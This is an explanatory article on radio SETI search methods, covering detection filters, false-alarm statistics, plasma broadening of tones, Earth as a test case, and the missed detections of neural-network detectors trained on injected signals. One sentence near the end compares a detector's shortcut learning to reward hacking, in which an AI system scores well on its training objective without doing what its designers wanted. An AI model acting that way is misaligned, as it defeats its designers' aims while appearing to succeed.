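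Astronomers check where a signal comes from by comparing pointings on and off the star. Price and colleagues observed each star for five minutes, then another position for five minutes, and did this three times. They kept a tone only if it appeared in all three on-star pointings and in none of the others. Brzycki and colleagues note that this filter will reject a transmitter that switches on and off if it appears in only one or two of the on-star pointings. The filter will also reject a real tone if unrelated interference turns up within 600 hertz of it in an off-star pointing. Interference can pass if its strength happens to rise and fall in step with the five-minute pattern. UCLA's filter, which removes any signal found in more than one direction, sometimes misses interference because the software measures slightly different frequencies or drift rates for it in two scans and does not match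 them up.

Finally, people look at the spectrograms that remain. In the Breakthrough Listen survey, the 51.71 million hits had shrunk to 21,117 events, which the software sorted into 6,154 groups. The team checked the off-star pointings for faint traces that the software had missed, and attributed every group to interference. UCLA's two filters marked about 99.5% of its roughly 100 million signals as human-made, and people judged the rest to be human-made too. People catch mistakes that a fixed rule cannot, but they can also dismiss a real tone that looks like familiar interference. Even a tone that meets every criterion may go undetected, since pipelines differ greatly in the share of signals they detect.

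### Why designers accept misses

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, treat a search as a series of yes-or-no verdicts, one for each target. Their *true positive probability* (TPP) is the same as recall. The *confounding positive probability* (CPP) is the chance that something else triggers a detection, whether or not a real signal is present. If a fraction *f* of targets have a real signal, the chance of a positive verdict for any one target is

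CPP + (1 − CPP) × *f* × TPP

They then ask how much one verdict should change the odds that some targets have signals, as opposed to none. If every value of *f* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the verdict multiplies those odds by

- 1 + (TPP ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ CPP − 1) for a positive
- 1 − TPP ÷ 2 for a null result

A positive result can therefore shift the odds by almost any factor if CPP is close enough to zero, whereas a null result can at most halve them. Even a perfect detector would need nine null results in a row to shift the odds tenfold towards "none".

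The 2 in both formulas comes from assuming that *f* averages one half. That is a very high average for a search that has found nothing since it began in 1960. Replacing one half with a smaller average shows what happens when real signals are rare.

| TPP | CPP | A positive multiplies the odds by (average *f* = ½) | A positive multiplies the odds by (average *f* = 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
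| 90% | 1 in a thousand | 451 | 1.0009 |
| 45% | 1 in a million | 225,001 | 1.45 |
| 9% | 1 in a billion | about 45 million | 91 |

When signals are rare, a positive from the detector with 90% recall is almost useless as evidence, because interference would explain it just as well. Researchers would have to take a positive from the detector with 9% recall seriously. Recall can only rise from 9% to 100%, about elevenfold, while CPP can fall by many factors of ten, so a designer who wants a convincing detection will reduce CPP first and accept missing some signals.

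The table doesn't show how often a positive will occur. If astronomers search a million targets and exactly one has a signal, the strictest detector will probably produce no false alarms, but it has a 91% chance of missing the signal. A stricter detector makes a detection more believable but less likely. At the limit, where TPP is zero, Kipping and Wright call the experiment "impotent" because no result could be informative.

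Kipping and Wright also point out that nobody can state the TPP for aliens in general, because it depends on how aliens behave. They recommend testing instead for signals that no known process could produce without aliens, for which researchers can estimate both probabilities. But a signal that passes might still come from an undiscovered natural process or a secret satellite. To claim odds of ten to one in favour of aliens, researchers would have to put the combined chance of all such explanations below one in eleven, even if they were certain that no known process was responsible. Kipping and Wright think that radio SETI might meet this standard with a detailed message. A bare tone would be less convincing, because senders who narrow their signal to make it easier to find also remove the information that would prove what it was.

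### The tone from K2-155

A signal can pass the usual filters and still need a lot of work, as did the tone that the 500-metre FAST telescope picked up from the direction of K2-155. In *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied new software to 2021 observations of 33 planetary systems. FAST's receiver has 19 beams, each covering a different patch of sky, so one can stay on the star while the other 18 observe off-star at the same time. The software made 139,127 detections and grouped them into 6,402 events, of which 803 survived the comparison between beams. After the team inspected these by eye, two remained: the K2-155 tone and a signal from the direction of the star Kepler-438, which earlier researchers had already attributed to interference.

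The other was the tone from K2-155, a star about 238 light-years away with three known planets. The tone was continuous, at 1,148.4167 MHz with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15, and it appeared in none of the other 18 beams. Its frequency fell by 0.038 hertz per second, which implies a relative acceleration of about one centimetre per second squared. The Earth's rotation can contribute up to three times that at FAST's latitude, so the drift was plausible for a distant source.

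Li and colleagues then separated the two polarisations, which their software had at first added together. The tone was strong in one and absent from the other. A distant transmitter could in principle produce this pattern, but the pattern is a common sign of interference or an instrument fault. They also checked three other stars that FAST had observed the same day and found faint features near the same frequency in all three, again mostly in that one polarisation. The pipeline had not listed these features as candidates because two were below its threshold and it had rejected the third as interference, so the steps meant to reduce false alarms had also excluded the best evidence that this tone was a false alarm.

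Nobody has identified the source. Aircraft navigation systems use this part of the spectrum, but they mostly send short pulses. The known satellite frequencies are tens of megahertz away, and a satellite would not easily explain the strong polarisation. The features near the other stars differ from the K2-155 tone in strength or drift, and Li and colleagues say the resemblance could be a coincidence. They consider a human or instrumental origin more plausible than an extraterrestrial one and have kept the tone as a low-priority candidate. This seems right, but a search that relied only on narrowness, drift and position would have had no reason to give the tone low priority.

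### The Wow! signal

The Wow! signal of 1977 was close to the hydrogen frequency, where Cocconi and Morrison had recommended listening. *Arecibo Wow! I* (2024) proposed an astrophysical explanation for the signal. *Arecibo Wow! II* (Méndez et al., 2025) used the observatory's original data to revise the signal's position, strength and frequency.

*Arecibo Wow! I* puts the signal's width at around 10,000 hertz, ten times that of some masers (natural sources that amplify radio waves much as a laser amplifies light) and a thousand times that of the signals many current searches look for. Kipping and Wright treat 10,000 hertz as an upper limit, so the signal may have been narrower. At the full 10,000 hertz, it would have spread across more than 3,000 of UCLA's channels. Margot gives its width as about one part in 100,000 of its frequency, ten times his minimum for natural sources. He writes that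 SETI's most famous candidate does not count as narrowband under a definition strict enough to rule out a natural origin.

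## Signals that a narrowband search misses

A radio tone that is a fraction of a hertz wide when it is transmitted can be too wide for a narrowband search by the time it reaches Earth. Some civilisations may never send a tone, either because their technology has no use for one or because a tone is a poor way to carry a message. Spacecraft measurements provide good evidence that tones widen. The evidence that civilisations stop sending tones comes from Earth alone, and part of the argument that tones carry messages poorly comes from a thought experiment.

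### Tones that widen on the way

The Sun and other stars constantly give off a wind of plasma, a gas of charged particles. The wind is turbulent, so its electrons form clumps. A radio wave bends slightly as it passes through the clumps, and because the wind carries them across the wave's path, parts of the wave also pick up small Doppler shifts. A signal sent at a single frequency therefore arrives spread over a range of frequencies.

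Earlier searches allowed for this effect near the Sun but not near the sender's star. In *A 1.1 to 1.9 GHz SETI Survey of the Kepler Field* (2013), astronomers calculated that the Sun's plasma would widen a tone by only about 0.014 hertz in their observations, so they ignored the widening. *SETI Observations of Exoplanets with the Allen Telescope Array* (2016) also considered plasma in the solar system, "not counting similar effects on the transmitter side". Astronomers can limit the Sun's effect by pointing their telescopes well away from it, but they cannot choose the path that a signal takes out of its own planetary system.

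Gajjar and Brown (2026), in *Exo–IPM Scattering as a Hidden Gatekeeper of Narrowband Technosignatures*, made the first systematic estimate of what happens on that path. In their model, the amount of broadening is proportional to

wind speed × turbulence^(3/5) ÷ (frequency^(6/5) × distance^(9/5))

where "distance" is how close the signal's path comes to the star. A path that passes twice as close widens a tone about 3.5 times as much, and a tone at a tenth of the frequency widens about 16 times as much.

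Radio signals from spacecraft provide a test of the model near the Sun. When a probe passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, its radio tone travels through the solar wind at a known distance from the Sun, and engineers can measure how wide the tone has become. Gajjar and Brown compiled such measurements from missions including Mariner IV, Voyager 2, Cassini and Rosetta. The broadening fell as distance to the power of 1.86, close to the 1.8 that the model predicts. Their fitted formula implies that a tone at 1 gigahertz (GHz) widens by about 9 hertz if it passes 5 solar radii from the centre of the Sun, by 1.8 hertz at 10 radii, and by less than 0.01 hertz at the Earth's distance of 215 radii.

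This is solid evidence for stars like the Sun. But about three quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer, and nobody has measured the turbulence around one. Gajjar and Brown scaled the solar values instead. They assumed winds 1 to 8 times as fast and turbulence 0.3 to 150 times as strong.

They then simulated a survey at 1 GHz of a million planetary systems, each with a transmitter at a random point on a random orbit. About 70% of the systems widened a tone by more than 1 hertz, and over 30% by more than 10 hertz. At 100 MHz, about 60% widened it by more than 100 hertz. In fewer than 3% of cases, the signal also passed through a coronal mass ejection, an eruption of plasma from the star, which could widen it by over 1,000 hertz.

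Broadening leaves the total power of the signal the same but spreads it over more channels, so the peak that the software looks for gets weaker. If a 1-hertz tone widens by *b* hertz, its peak signal-to-noise ratio falls to a fraction

(2 ÷ π) × arctan(1 ÷ *b*)

of what it was. The distance at which a search can detect a given transmitter shrinks by the square root of this fraction, and the volume of space it covers shrinks by the cube of the change in distance.

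| Broadening | Peak signal-to-noise | Detection distance | Volume searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hertz | 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 10 hertz | 6% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 100 hertz | 0.6% | 8% | 0.05% |

If every tone arrives 10 hertz wide, a search designed for 1-hertz tones will cover less than 2% of the volume it seems to cover. It could still find a 10-hertz tone if the transmitter were about 16 times as powerful.

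Software can recover part of the loss by adding neighbouring channels together. If a tone has widened by 10 hertz, ten 1-hertz channels hold half its power and √10 times as much noise as one channel. Adding them raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 6% to 16% of its original value. SETI@home, which ran on volunteers' home computers, looked for signals of many widths between 0.07 and 1,221 hertz, but Gajjar and Brown note that it covered only 2.5 MHz of the radio spectrum. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) cites Gajjar and Brown's work as a reason to look for slightly broadened signals as well as those that fill a single channel.

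Several of Gajjar and Brown's assumptions probably make the problem look more common than it is. They considered only planets on the far side of their stars, where a signal must pass the star to reach Earth. A planet in a circular orbit spends half its time on the near side, where its signal travels away from the densest plasma. They also judged that turbulence around red dwarfs was most likely 5 to 30 times the Sun's, but in their simulation they made every value from 0.3 to 150 equally likely. About 80% of the simulated red dwarfs therefore had turbulence above the likeliest range. A tone widens about 2.4 times as much at 75 times the Sun's turbulence, the middle of the simulated range, as it does at 17 times, near the middle of the likeliest range.

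The strength of the winds is also in dispute. Gajjar and Brown acknowledge that Hubble Space Telescope observations suggest most red dwarfs have winds no stronger than the Sun's. But they doubt that those measurements, made where the wind meets interstellar gas, describe conditions close to the star.

Margot replies that his search at UCLA is "mostly immune" because it now concentrates on Sun-like stars. The spacecraft data support him. At 1 GHz, a tone widens by 3 hertz, the width of one of his channels, only if its path comes within about 8 radii of a Sun-like star. A signal from a planet at the Earth's distance from such a star would pass that close for only about four days a year, even if we saw the planet's orbit exactly edge-on.

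But only 33 of the 151 stars that UCLA has targeted since 2016 belong to the set of Sun-like stars, which it observed in 2024 and 2025. The telescope's beam also takes in thousands of other stars, and Margot includes these when he calculates how rare transmitters must be. His reply therefore applies better to the search of his recent targets than to that calculation. The 3-hertz channels do reduce the loss, since each captures 19% of the power of a tone that has widened by 10 hertz, compared with 6% for a 1-hertz channel.

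Broadening could also help astronomers confirm a detection. It should be greatest when the planet passes behind its star, so the width of a real tone might rise and fall once per orbit, which interference from Earth would not be expected to do. Gajjar and Brown suggest that broadening may partly explain why searches have found nothing, but they have not yet calculated how much it weakens the results of past surveys.

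### Earth as a test case

A search can allow for broadening by accepting wider signals, but this will not help it find a civilisation that uses no strong transmitters. Such a civilisation falls in the *coverage gap*, the part of the target that a criterion could never match. Nobody knows how large this gap is for narrow tones, because measuring it would require a list of civilisations and what they emit. We know of only one civilisation, our own, and researchers have tested their methods on it.

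In December 1990, the Galileo spacecraft passed within 960 kilometres of Earth's surface on its way to Jupiter. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded NASA to use its instruments to look for life here. According to Scientific American's *How Would We Know There’s Life on Earth?*, his team treated life as the "hypothesis of last resort" for anything they found. The spacecraft detected oxygen, methane and the infrared signature of vegetation. Its sharpest photographs, of Australia and Antarctica, showed no sign of civilisation, and it made its closest approach in daylight, so it could not detect city lights. But it picked up narrowband radio signals that seemed to carry information, and the team attributed these to intelligent life.

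The narrowband criterion therefore worked in the only case where anyone could check the answer, while the photographs did not reveal the more than five billion people living on the planet. But according to an article in The Conversation, the same flyby at any time before the twentieth century would have found no definite evidence of a civilisation. The result also depended on being very close, and a telescope near another star would have a much harder task.

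*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away astronomers could detect present-day Earth with today's instruments or ones in development.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser communication with spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
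| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| Extra heat from a large city | 0.0005 |

The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so nobody near another star could detect the last three with this equipment. Some of the other figures rest on generous assumptions. For nitrogen dioxide, Sheikh and colleagues assumed a cloudless planet, 300 hours on a large space telescope that NASA has not yet built, and the pollution level of 1980, which was two to three times today's.

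The radar figure holds only if the beam is pointing at the observer and the tone arrives just 0.01 hertz wide. Astronomers use planetary radar only occasionally. If plasma widened the tone to 1 hertz, the observer would need channels 100 times as wide, which would let in ten times as much noise and reduce the reach to about 3,800 light-years.

NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft are less powerful but more regular. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) draws on 20 years of logs from the Deep Space Network, the antennas that NASA uses for these transmissions. Most transmissions went out along the plane of the planets' orbits, because that is where the spacecraft are. An observer who watched when Earth and Mars lined up would have had a 77% chance of looking during a transmission, about 400,000 times the chance for a random observer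 at a random time. The researchers recommend looking at planetary systems that we see edge-on, when two of their planets line up.

This advice has a drawback that follows from Gajjar and Brown's model. Many of the logged transmissions went towards the Sun, so an observer beyond it would receive them through the densest part of the solar wind. A planet in an edge-on system also passes directly behind its star once per orbit. Astronomers who follow the advice should therefore be ready for some tones to arrive broadened.

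### Weaker and wider transmitters

Earth's steadier radio emissions have become harder to detect because they are wider in bandwidth as well as weaker. In 1978, astronomers studying Earth's radio leakage found that the most detectable signals came from military radar and television stations. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, write that television transmitters have since become less important because of cable and the internet, while mobile-phone networks have spread across the planet. Military radar is still the most powerful source.

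Researchers used a public database of more than 30 million entries to estimate the radio leakage from mobile networks. Each tower emits only 100 or 200 watts, mostly towards the horizon, so a distant observer receives the most power from towers that are just coming into or going out of view as the Earth turns. The combined leakage peaks at about 4 billion watts, but even a civilisation within 10 light-years could not detect it with a telescope like the one at Green Bank. The estimate leaves out newer 5G networks and satellites, and the data come from volunteers' phones, so coverage is patchy in poorer countries.

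A closer or more sensitive telescope might still miss these signals if it searched only for narrow tones. A modern mobile signal can be 20 MHz wide, which would spread it across nearly seven million of UCLA's frequency channels. If the network transmitted at higher power, the signal would be brighter in all of them but still wouldn't look like a tone.

Sheikh and colleagues provide the best argument that narrowband searches are still relevant. In their table, radio makes Earth detectable from about 2,000 times farther away than anything else does, and the radar responsible for that range sends narrow tones. But they warn against using their results to argue for or against any one kind of search, because the civilisations that are easiest to find may have technology far beyond ours. Margot, who has operated such a radar, thinks the chance of picking up another civilisation's by accident is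 small. A search for leakage must therefore choose between strong signals that rarely point at Earth and steady ones that are weak and wide.

### How long a civilisation stays detectable

If other civilisations change their technology as quickly as humans have, each may be detectable only briefly. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, turns this idea into a formula. He gives a civilisation a level of technology, *K*, which grows exponentially at a rate α. Below some level *K*min, its technology is too weak or primitive for us to detect from another star. Above *K*max, it uses methods that our instruments cannot pick up. The time it spends between the two is

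detectable time = ln(*K*max ÷ *K*min) ÷ α

where α is ln 2 divided by the time that technology takes to double. Suppose that technology doubles every five years and that the upper level is a million times the lower one. Then α is 0.139 per year, ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, and the civilisation stays detectable for about 100 years. Put more simply, it takes about 20 doublings to improve a technology a millionfold, and 20 × 5 = 100.

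The answer depends much more on the doubling time than on the two levels. It is about 2,000 years if the doubling time is 100 years, and about 20 years if the doubling time is one year. If the upper level were a trillion times the lower one, instead of a million, each figure would only double.

Garrett points out that searches will therefore tend to find civilisations that develop slowly. If equal numbers arose with doubling times of 5 and 100 years, about 20 times as many slow ones as fast ones would be detectable at any moment. Using optimistic guesses for how often life and technology arise, he estimates that if each civilisation were detectable for 100 years, about one in the Galaxy would be detectable at a time.

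The formula is easier to trust than its inputs. Nobody knows how to measure *K*. Garrett takes his slower doubling times from a rough estimate of how fast human knowledge grew, and says only that a factor of a million "seems a reasonable estimate". He also assumes steady exponential growth, although individual technologies usually improve quickly and then level off. He argues that new technologies keep replacing those that have levelled off, so exponential growth may describe the total.

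A more serious difficulty is that people do not always stop using a technology when they invent a better one. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) uses Earth as its main example of the shift away from narrowband signals. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful narrowband broadcasters dominated Earth's radio emissions, and since then large numbers of weak wideband devices have taken over. Garrett concludes that narrowband searches are already partly mismatched to our own technology. That is true of broadcasting, but astronomers and space agencies still send powerful tones for radar and for contact with spacecraft, so Earth's narrowband emissions did not end with the 60-year broadcasting window.

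Garrett also accepts that a beacon could outlast its builders' own use of similar technology, since it might run for thousands of years without maintenance or an advanced society might choose to keep it going. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt searches for leakage, but a much weaker reason to doubt searches for deliberate beacons, and most narrowband searches are for beacons. He recommends adding wideband searches, which have their own false-alarm problems.

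### Messages that look like noise

A sender who cares about information will usually want a wide signal. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy channel can carry. For noise that is equally strong at every frequency, the limit is

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

where both signal and noise are the power in each hertz. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) applies this to signals between stars. Suppose that a received signal has ten times as much power in total as the noise in a single hertz. If the sender packs it all into 1 hertz, it can carry at most 3.5 bits per second. Spreading the same power over 10 hertz raises the limit to 10 bits per second, and spreading it over 1,000 hertz raises it to 14.4. In that last case, the signal in each hertz is only 1% as strong as the noise, so a search for narrow tones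 would have little hope of noticing it.

An efficient message also lacks the patterns that might reveal it. If a sender uses the four symbols of a code equally often and in no predictable order, each symbol carries 2 bits. If one symbol makes up 85% of the message and each of the others 5%, the average falls to about 0.85 bits per symbol, because the receiver can usually guess what comes next. Someone who did not know the code could recognise the second message by its most common symbol, but the first would look like random noise.

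In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore asked what this means for a message made of light or radio waves. They imagined a tube with perfectly reflecting walls, in which a sender can arrange the radiation into any possible state. Each state stands for a different message. The sender has a fixed average energy per message and wants to know how often to use each state to send the most information.

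Physicists already knew the answer to an equivalent problem. Shannon's formula for information, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each message, is the same as the formula for the entropy of a gas of photons (particles of light). For a fixed average energy, the entropy is greatest when the average number of photons in each state of energy *E* is

1 ÷ (e^(*E*/*T*) − 1)

where *T* is a temperature in units of energy, which depends on how much energy the sender can spend. This is the formula for *black-body radiation*, the glow of an object that gives off light only because it is warm. Most stars have roughly this spectrum. If the sender now opens one end of the tube, the radiation travels to the receiver as a message. Anyone who doesn't know the code will see only a warm object. Looking harder would not help, because any pattern that remained would mean that the sender could have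 fitted in more information.

No detection criterion could find such a message by its form alone, and neither could a detector that learned from examples. But the result relies on several assumptions:

- The channel adds no noise.
- The sender cares only about how much information a given amount of energy will carry.
- The receiver can record where each photon arrives as well as its energy, timing and polarisation.
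- The sender knows where the receiver is and how large it is.

Lachmann and colleagues call their argument only a thought experiment and do not show how to build such a transmitter. They also found that dropping either of the last two assumptions changes the result. The best broadcast to receivers in unknown places has what they call a one-dimensional black-body spectrum, which is "easily distinguished" from the ordinary kind. At low frequencies, an ordinary black body's brightness rises with the square of the frequency, while the one-dimensional version's brightness stays constant. A signal that looks exactly like ordinary black-body radiation therefore requires a private link between a sender and receiver who know about each other. Astronomers on Earth could mistake that signal for a star only if they were in the path of the beam.

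The best spectrum also depends on the noise. Shannon showed that a sender should use the frequencies where noise is lowest, and add power until signal and noise together reach the same level at each frequency used. The resulting spectrum need not resemble that of a warm object.

Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, argues that even a perfect black body would not pass for a star, because real stars contain elements that absorb particular colours and leave dark lines in their spectra. A practical sender would also skip the frequencies that interstellar gas absorbs. Its signal would probably cut off abruptly at the edge of each skipped band, whereas natural absorption fades in gradually.

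Hippke also doubts that senders would gain much from a black-body spectrum. A narrow laser beam can encode information in the exact timing and colour of each photon, with about ten billion combinations per second. Spreading the light over a full spectrum would carry noticeably more information only if the receiver collected far more than ten billion photons per second, and a source that bright would stand out in the sky. His work doesn't support narrowband radio searches either, because he calculates that the best wavelength for sending data between stars is around one nanometre, in X-rays, which no radio telescope can detect.

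Optical searches can also miss efficient messages. Hippke considers a detector at Harvard that looks for flashes of at least 100 photons per square metre within five billionths of a second. A sender using much shorter flashes with fewer photons in each could transmit more than a billion bits per second without triggering the detector. The signal's total light could be nearly half as bright as Alpha Centauri A, one of the nearest stars.

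Astronomers found 17 stars, in a survey of 789,593, whose spectra match a perfect black body to within about 1%. They think these are probably young white dwarfs, the hot remains of dead stars. Hippke expects more detailed observations to reveal faint absorption lines, but he would consider any star without them a prime candidate for SETI.

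## Detectors that learn from simulated signals

A programmer who writes a rule for finding narrow, drifting tones has to decide in advance what a signal looks like. A neural network doesn't need such a rule. It is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes until the program gives the right answers for a set of labelled examples. If the examples are spectrograms, some with a signal and some without, the network learns to tell them apart, and it may use patterns that nobody thought to write down.

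Training a network on labelled examples works well for recognising cats or tumours, because people have pictures of real ones. Nobody has a spectrogram of a signal from another civilisation, so researchers add simulated signals to real telescope data and train the network on those. They still have to decide what the simulated signals look like. Imran (2026) writes in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* that the assumption about a signal's shape "has moved from the search algorithm to the training data". The network can at least learn about interference from real data, because telescopes record plenty of it.

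### A search of 820 stars

*A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) applied a learned detector to 480 hours of Breakthrough Listen observations from Green Bank. One program compressed each spectrogram into eight numbers, and another used those numbers to test whether a signal was present in the three on-star pointings and absent from the three off-star ones. Half of the 120,000 main training examples contained a simulated signal, always a narrow tone that drifted at a constant rate and lasted through all three on-star pointings.

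On 24,000 test examples made in the same way, the system had a recall of 98.5%. On the real data, it flagged 2.9 million events. The team dropped the frequencies with the worst interference and kept only events that the system rated at 90% confidence or more, which left 20,515 to inspect by eye. Eight looked promising. They came from the directions of five stars, which the team observed again in May 2022 without finding anything similar.

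Earlier searches of the same stars with the standard software had missed all eight tones. But Margot and colleagues (2023), in *A Search for Technosignatures Around TESS exoplanets with the GBT*, then found five of them by running UCLA's pipeline on the same observations without any machine learning. Four of the five also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star. The fifth appeared less clearly in those observations, but it had the same shape as one of the others and was almost exactly 4 MHz away from it, so the team judged all five to be interference. The team did not try to detect the other three, because they drifted too fast for its software to follow in the archived data.

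The archive caused part of this problem. Each row of a spectrogram in Breakthrough Listen's files is an average of 51 consecutive spectra, so it covers about 17 seconds instead of a third of a second. A tone that drifts at 1 hertz per second crosses about six 3-hertz channels in that time and keeps only about 16% of its signal-to-noise ratio. Ma and colleagues also averaged every eight neighbouring channels to speed up training, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of a tone that fits in one channel by a further factor of √8, or about 2.8. Margot writes that the averaging "ruined the sensitivity" of the search for all but the slowest drift rates.

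The 98.5% recall does not include the loss from averaging over time. Ma and colleagues added simulated tones, with signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 50, to files that Breakthrough Listen had already averaged. A real tone with a fast drift would have lost most of its strength in the averaging. Ma and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They used too few fast-drifting examples, and accuracy fell to roughly 70% for simulated tones drifting at 8 hertz per second. Adding signals to the data may also have left traces that the system learned to recognise instead of the signals.

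Margot also objects that the training signals were all of one type. His group has since trained a similar network on simulated signals with a range of shapes, using data without averaging, and he reports that it detects types of signal that UCLA's pipeline could not. This narrows the coverage gap, but the researchers still had to choose the shapes.

### Fifteen thousand injected signals

Imran, an independent researcher, tested how a learned detector responds to signal shapes that differ from its training examples. In 2021, Breakthrough Listen held a public competition on Kaggle to find artificial signals hidden in Green Bank data. Each sample consists of six spectrograms, three taken with the telescope pointing at a star and three with it pointing away. Imran started with an image-recognition network that another participant had published, trained it once on the competition data and froze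 its weights so that every later test used the same detector.

The network gives each sample a score between 0 and 1. Imran set the threshold so that 99% of 10,800 signal-free samples scored below it. At that threshold, the detector found 663 of 1,200 competition signals held back from training, a recall of 55%.

Imran then added signals of ten shapes, each at five brightnesses, to 300 real backgrounds, for a total of 15,000 injections. Brightness here means the signal's peak relative to the typical random fluctuation in the noise, and it ranged from 0.25 to 4. Imran added the five shapes that represented genuine transmissions only to the on-star spectrograms, and the five that represented interference to all six spectrograms. A separate check used 100 slowly drifting tones of the familiar kind at each of two brightnesses.

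| Injected signal | Represents | Flagged at brightness 0.5 | Flagged at brightness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tone, slow drift | Real signal | 59% | 9% |
| Tone drifting 60 channels | Real signal | 41% | 2% |
| Curved tone | Real signal | 53% | 2% |
| S-shaped tone | Real signal | 25% (at 0.25) | 90% |
| Pulsed tone | Real signal | about 1% | about 1% |
| Dispersed burst | Real signal | about 1% | about 1% |
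| Tone drifting 45 channels | Interference | 63% | 2% |
| Four other kinds of interference | Interference | about 1% | about 1% |

The detector flagged 1.3% of the same backgrounds when Imran had added no signal. It therefore found pulsed tones and dispersed bursts (short pulses whose frequencies reach the telescope at different times) no more often than it flagged blank data. Making these signals brighter did not raise the detection rate. Each burst carried nearly five times the energy of a fast-drifting tone of the same brightness, so a lack of power does not explain why the detector missed the bursts.

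Imran had predicted that recall would fall steadily from the straight tones to the more unusual shapes, but recall was highest for the S-shaped tone. The competition's organisers say that not all of their signals were straight lines, and Imran did not check which shapes they used, so the network may have been trained on S-shaped or similar signals. Without that check, it is also only an assumption that the training data contained no pulsed signals.

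Imran also mapped which parts of a spectrogram influenced the network most. For pulsed tones, the network's response was 2.8 times as strong along the tone's own path as along the paths of tones from other samples, yet the score hardly changed. In 10 of 12 samples, blanking out the most influential parts raised the score more than blanking out random ones. The network seems to have responded to the pulses, but with parts of them lowering the score. If so, the fault may lie partly in how the network weights the features it detects, though twelve samples is a small number.

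The fall in recall with brightness is harder to understand, since a conventional search finds bright tones more easily than faint ones. Imran suggests two explanations. First, the bright signals may have looked unlike anything in the training data. The organisers rescaled each sample after adding a signal, which made the background around a bright signal look fainter, but Imran added signals to samples that the organisers had already rescaled. Second, the training signals may have been fainter than the interference around them, and the network may have learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference. If the rescaling is responsible, the fall is an artefact of the experiment, and the detector might do better on bright tones in real data. Imran could test this by rescaling the samples and scoring them again, but has not done so.

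### A detector that never looks away from the star

The false alarms have a clearer cause. The software discards the off-star spectrograms before passing the data to the network, so the network cannot use them to recognise interference. In the data the network received, the two fast-drifting tones in the table differed only in how steeply they drifted. The network flagged the one that represented interference 63% of the time and the one that represented a real signal 41% of the time.

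The detector did reject the other four kinds of interference, including a tone with no drift. It had no information about where they came from, so it must have rejected them based on how they looked. Imran calls this *shortcut learning*, in which a network matches the appearance of its examples instead of the property that defines the label. The result resembles reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted.

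This fault comes from the design that Imran borrowed and does not affect all learned detectors, since Ma and colleagues' system compared on-star and off-star pointings. Imran tried to fix it by adding a filter after the network. The filter averaged the on-star and off-star spectrograms separately over time, then subtracted one average from the other. If the largest difference was below a threshold, the filter rejected the detection. Before running it, Imran decided that the filter would count as a success only if it reduced false alarms and lowered recall by no more than ten percentage points.

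The filter cut false alarms from 188 in 300 to 2 for the interference that had caused the trouble, at brightness 0.5. But across all the tests, it kept only 25 of 1,775 genuine detections (1.4%), about the same share as it kept of the interference (1.2%). Measuring only the interference removed would have made the filter look much better than it was.

Averaging over time was again the main problem. A tone that drifts across 60 channels spends little time in any one of them, so it adds only about 5% of its brightness to each channel's average. Even a tone of brightness 4 adds only about 0.2, which is below the threshold of 1.03. Conventional software follows a tone along its path before comparing the two directions. Imran did not test a filter that does this, so the failure does not rule out a better repair.

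All these results come from a single training run, and another run might fail in different ways. The artificial signals were also simpler than real ones. Each on-star spectrogram repeated the same path, whereas a real tone would have kept drifting between pointings. About four in five of the backgrounds came from the network's training data. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to other detectors. The failure on pulses and bursts is still a serious warning, because the usual test on held-back competition signals did not reveal it.

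### What an injection test measures

Imran's experiment is an unusually broad *injection test*, the name for any test that adds artificial signals to real data. Such a test is valuable because it uses the telescope's actual noise and interference, and because the researchers know exactly what they added. It gives a recall for each kind of signal they inject. The recall for all real signals also depends on how common each kind is:

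overall recall = sum over all kinds of (share of real signals × recall for that kind)

UCLA's pipeline recovers 94% of injected tones. If half of all real signals were tones of that kind and the pipeline found none of the others, its overall recall would be 47%. If a tenth were, its recall would be 9.4%. Injection tests cannot measure what share of real signals are such tones, because that depends on what other civilisations transmit.

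Even a perfect result can be weak evidence. *An Improved Machine Learning Approach for RFI Mitigation* (Zhao, Luan and Chao, 2025) tested a new interference filter on five hours of data from the FAST telescope. Earlier steps had removed about 99.99% of the data, leaving 47,779 hits, of which 294 were artificial signals known as "birdies". The filter treats hits that crowd together in time and frequency as interference and keeps the more isolated ones. It kept all 294 birdies and removed about 78% of the other hits.

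But Zhao and colleagues had tried different values for the filter's main setting, which determines how near two hits must be to count as neighbours, and picked the one that removed the most hits without losing a birdie. The filter therefore got a perfect score because they had tuned it to, and they would have needed fresh birdies to test it. Every birdie also occupied a single frequency. The filter assumes that real signals are narrow, so it might well mistake a wideband transmission for interference and remove it. As Imran points out, the test doesn't show how many signals of other shapes the filter would lose.

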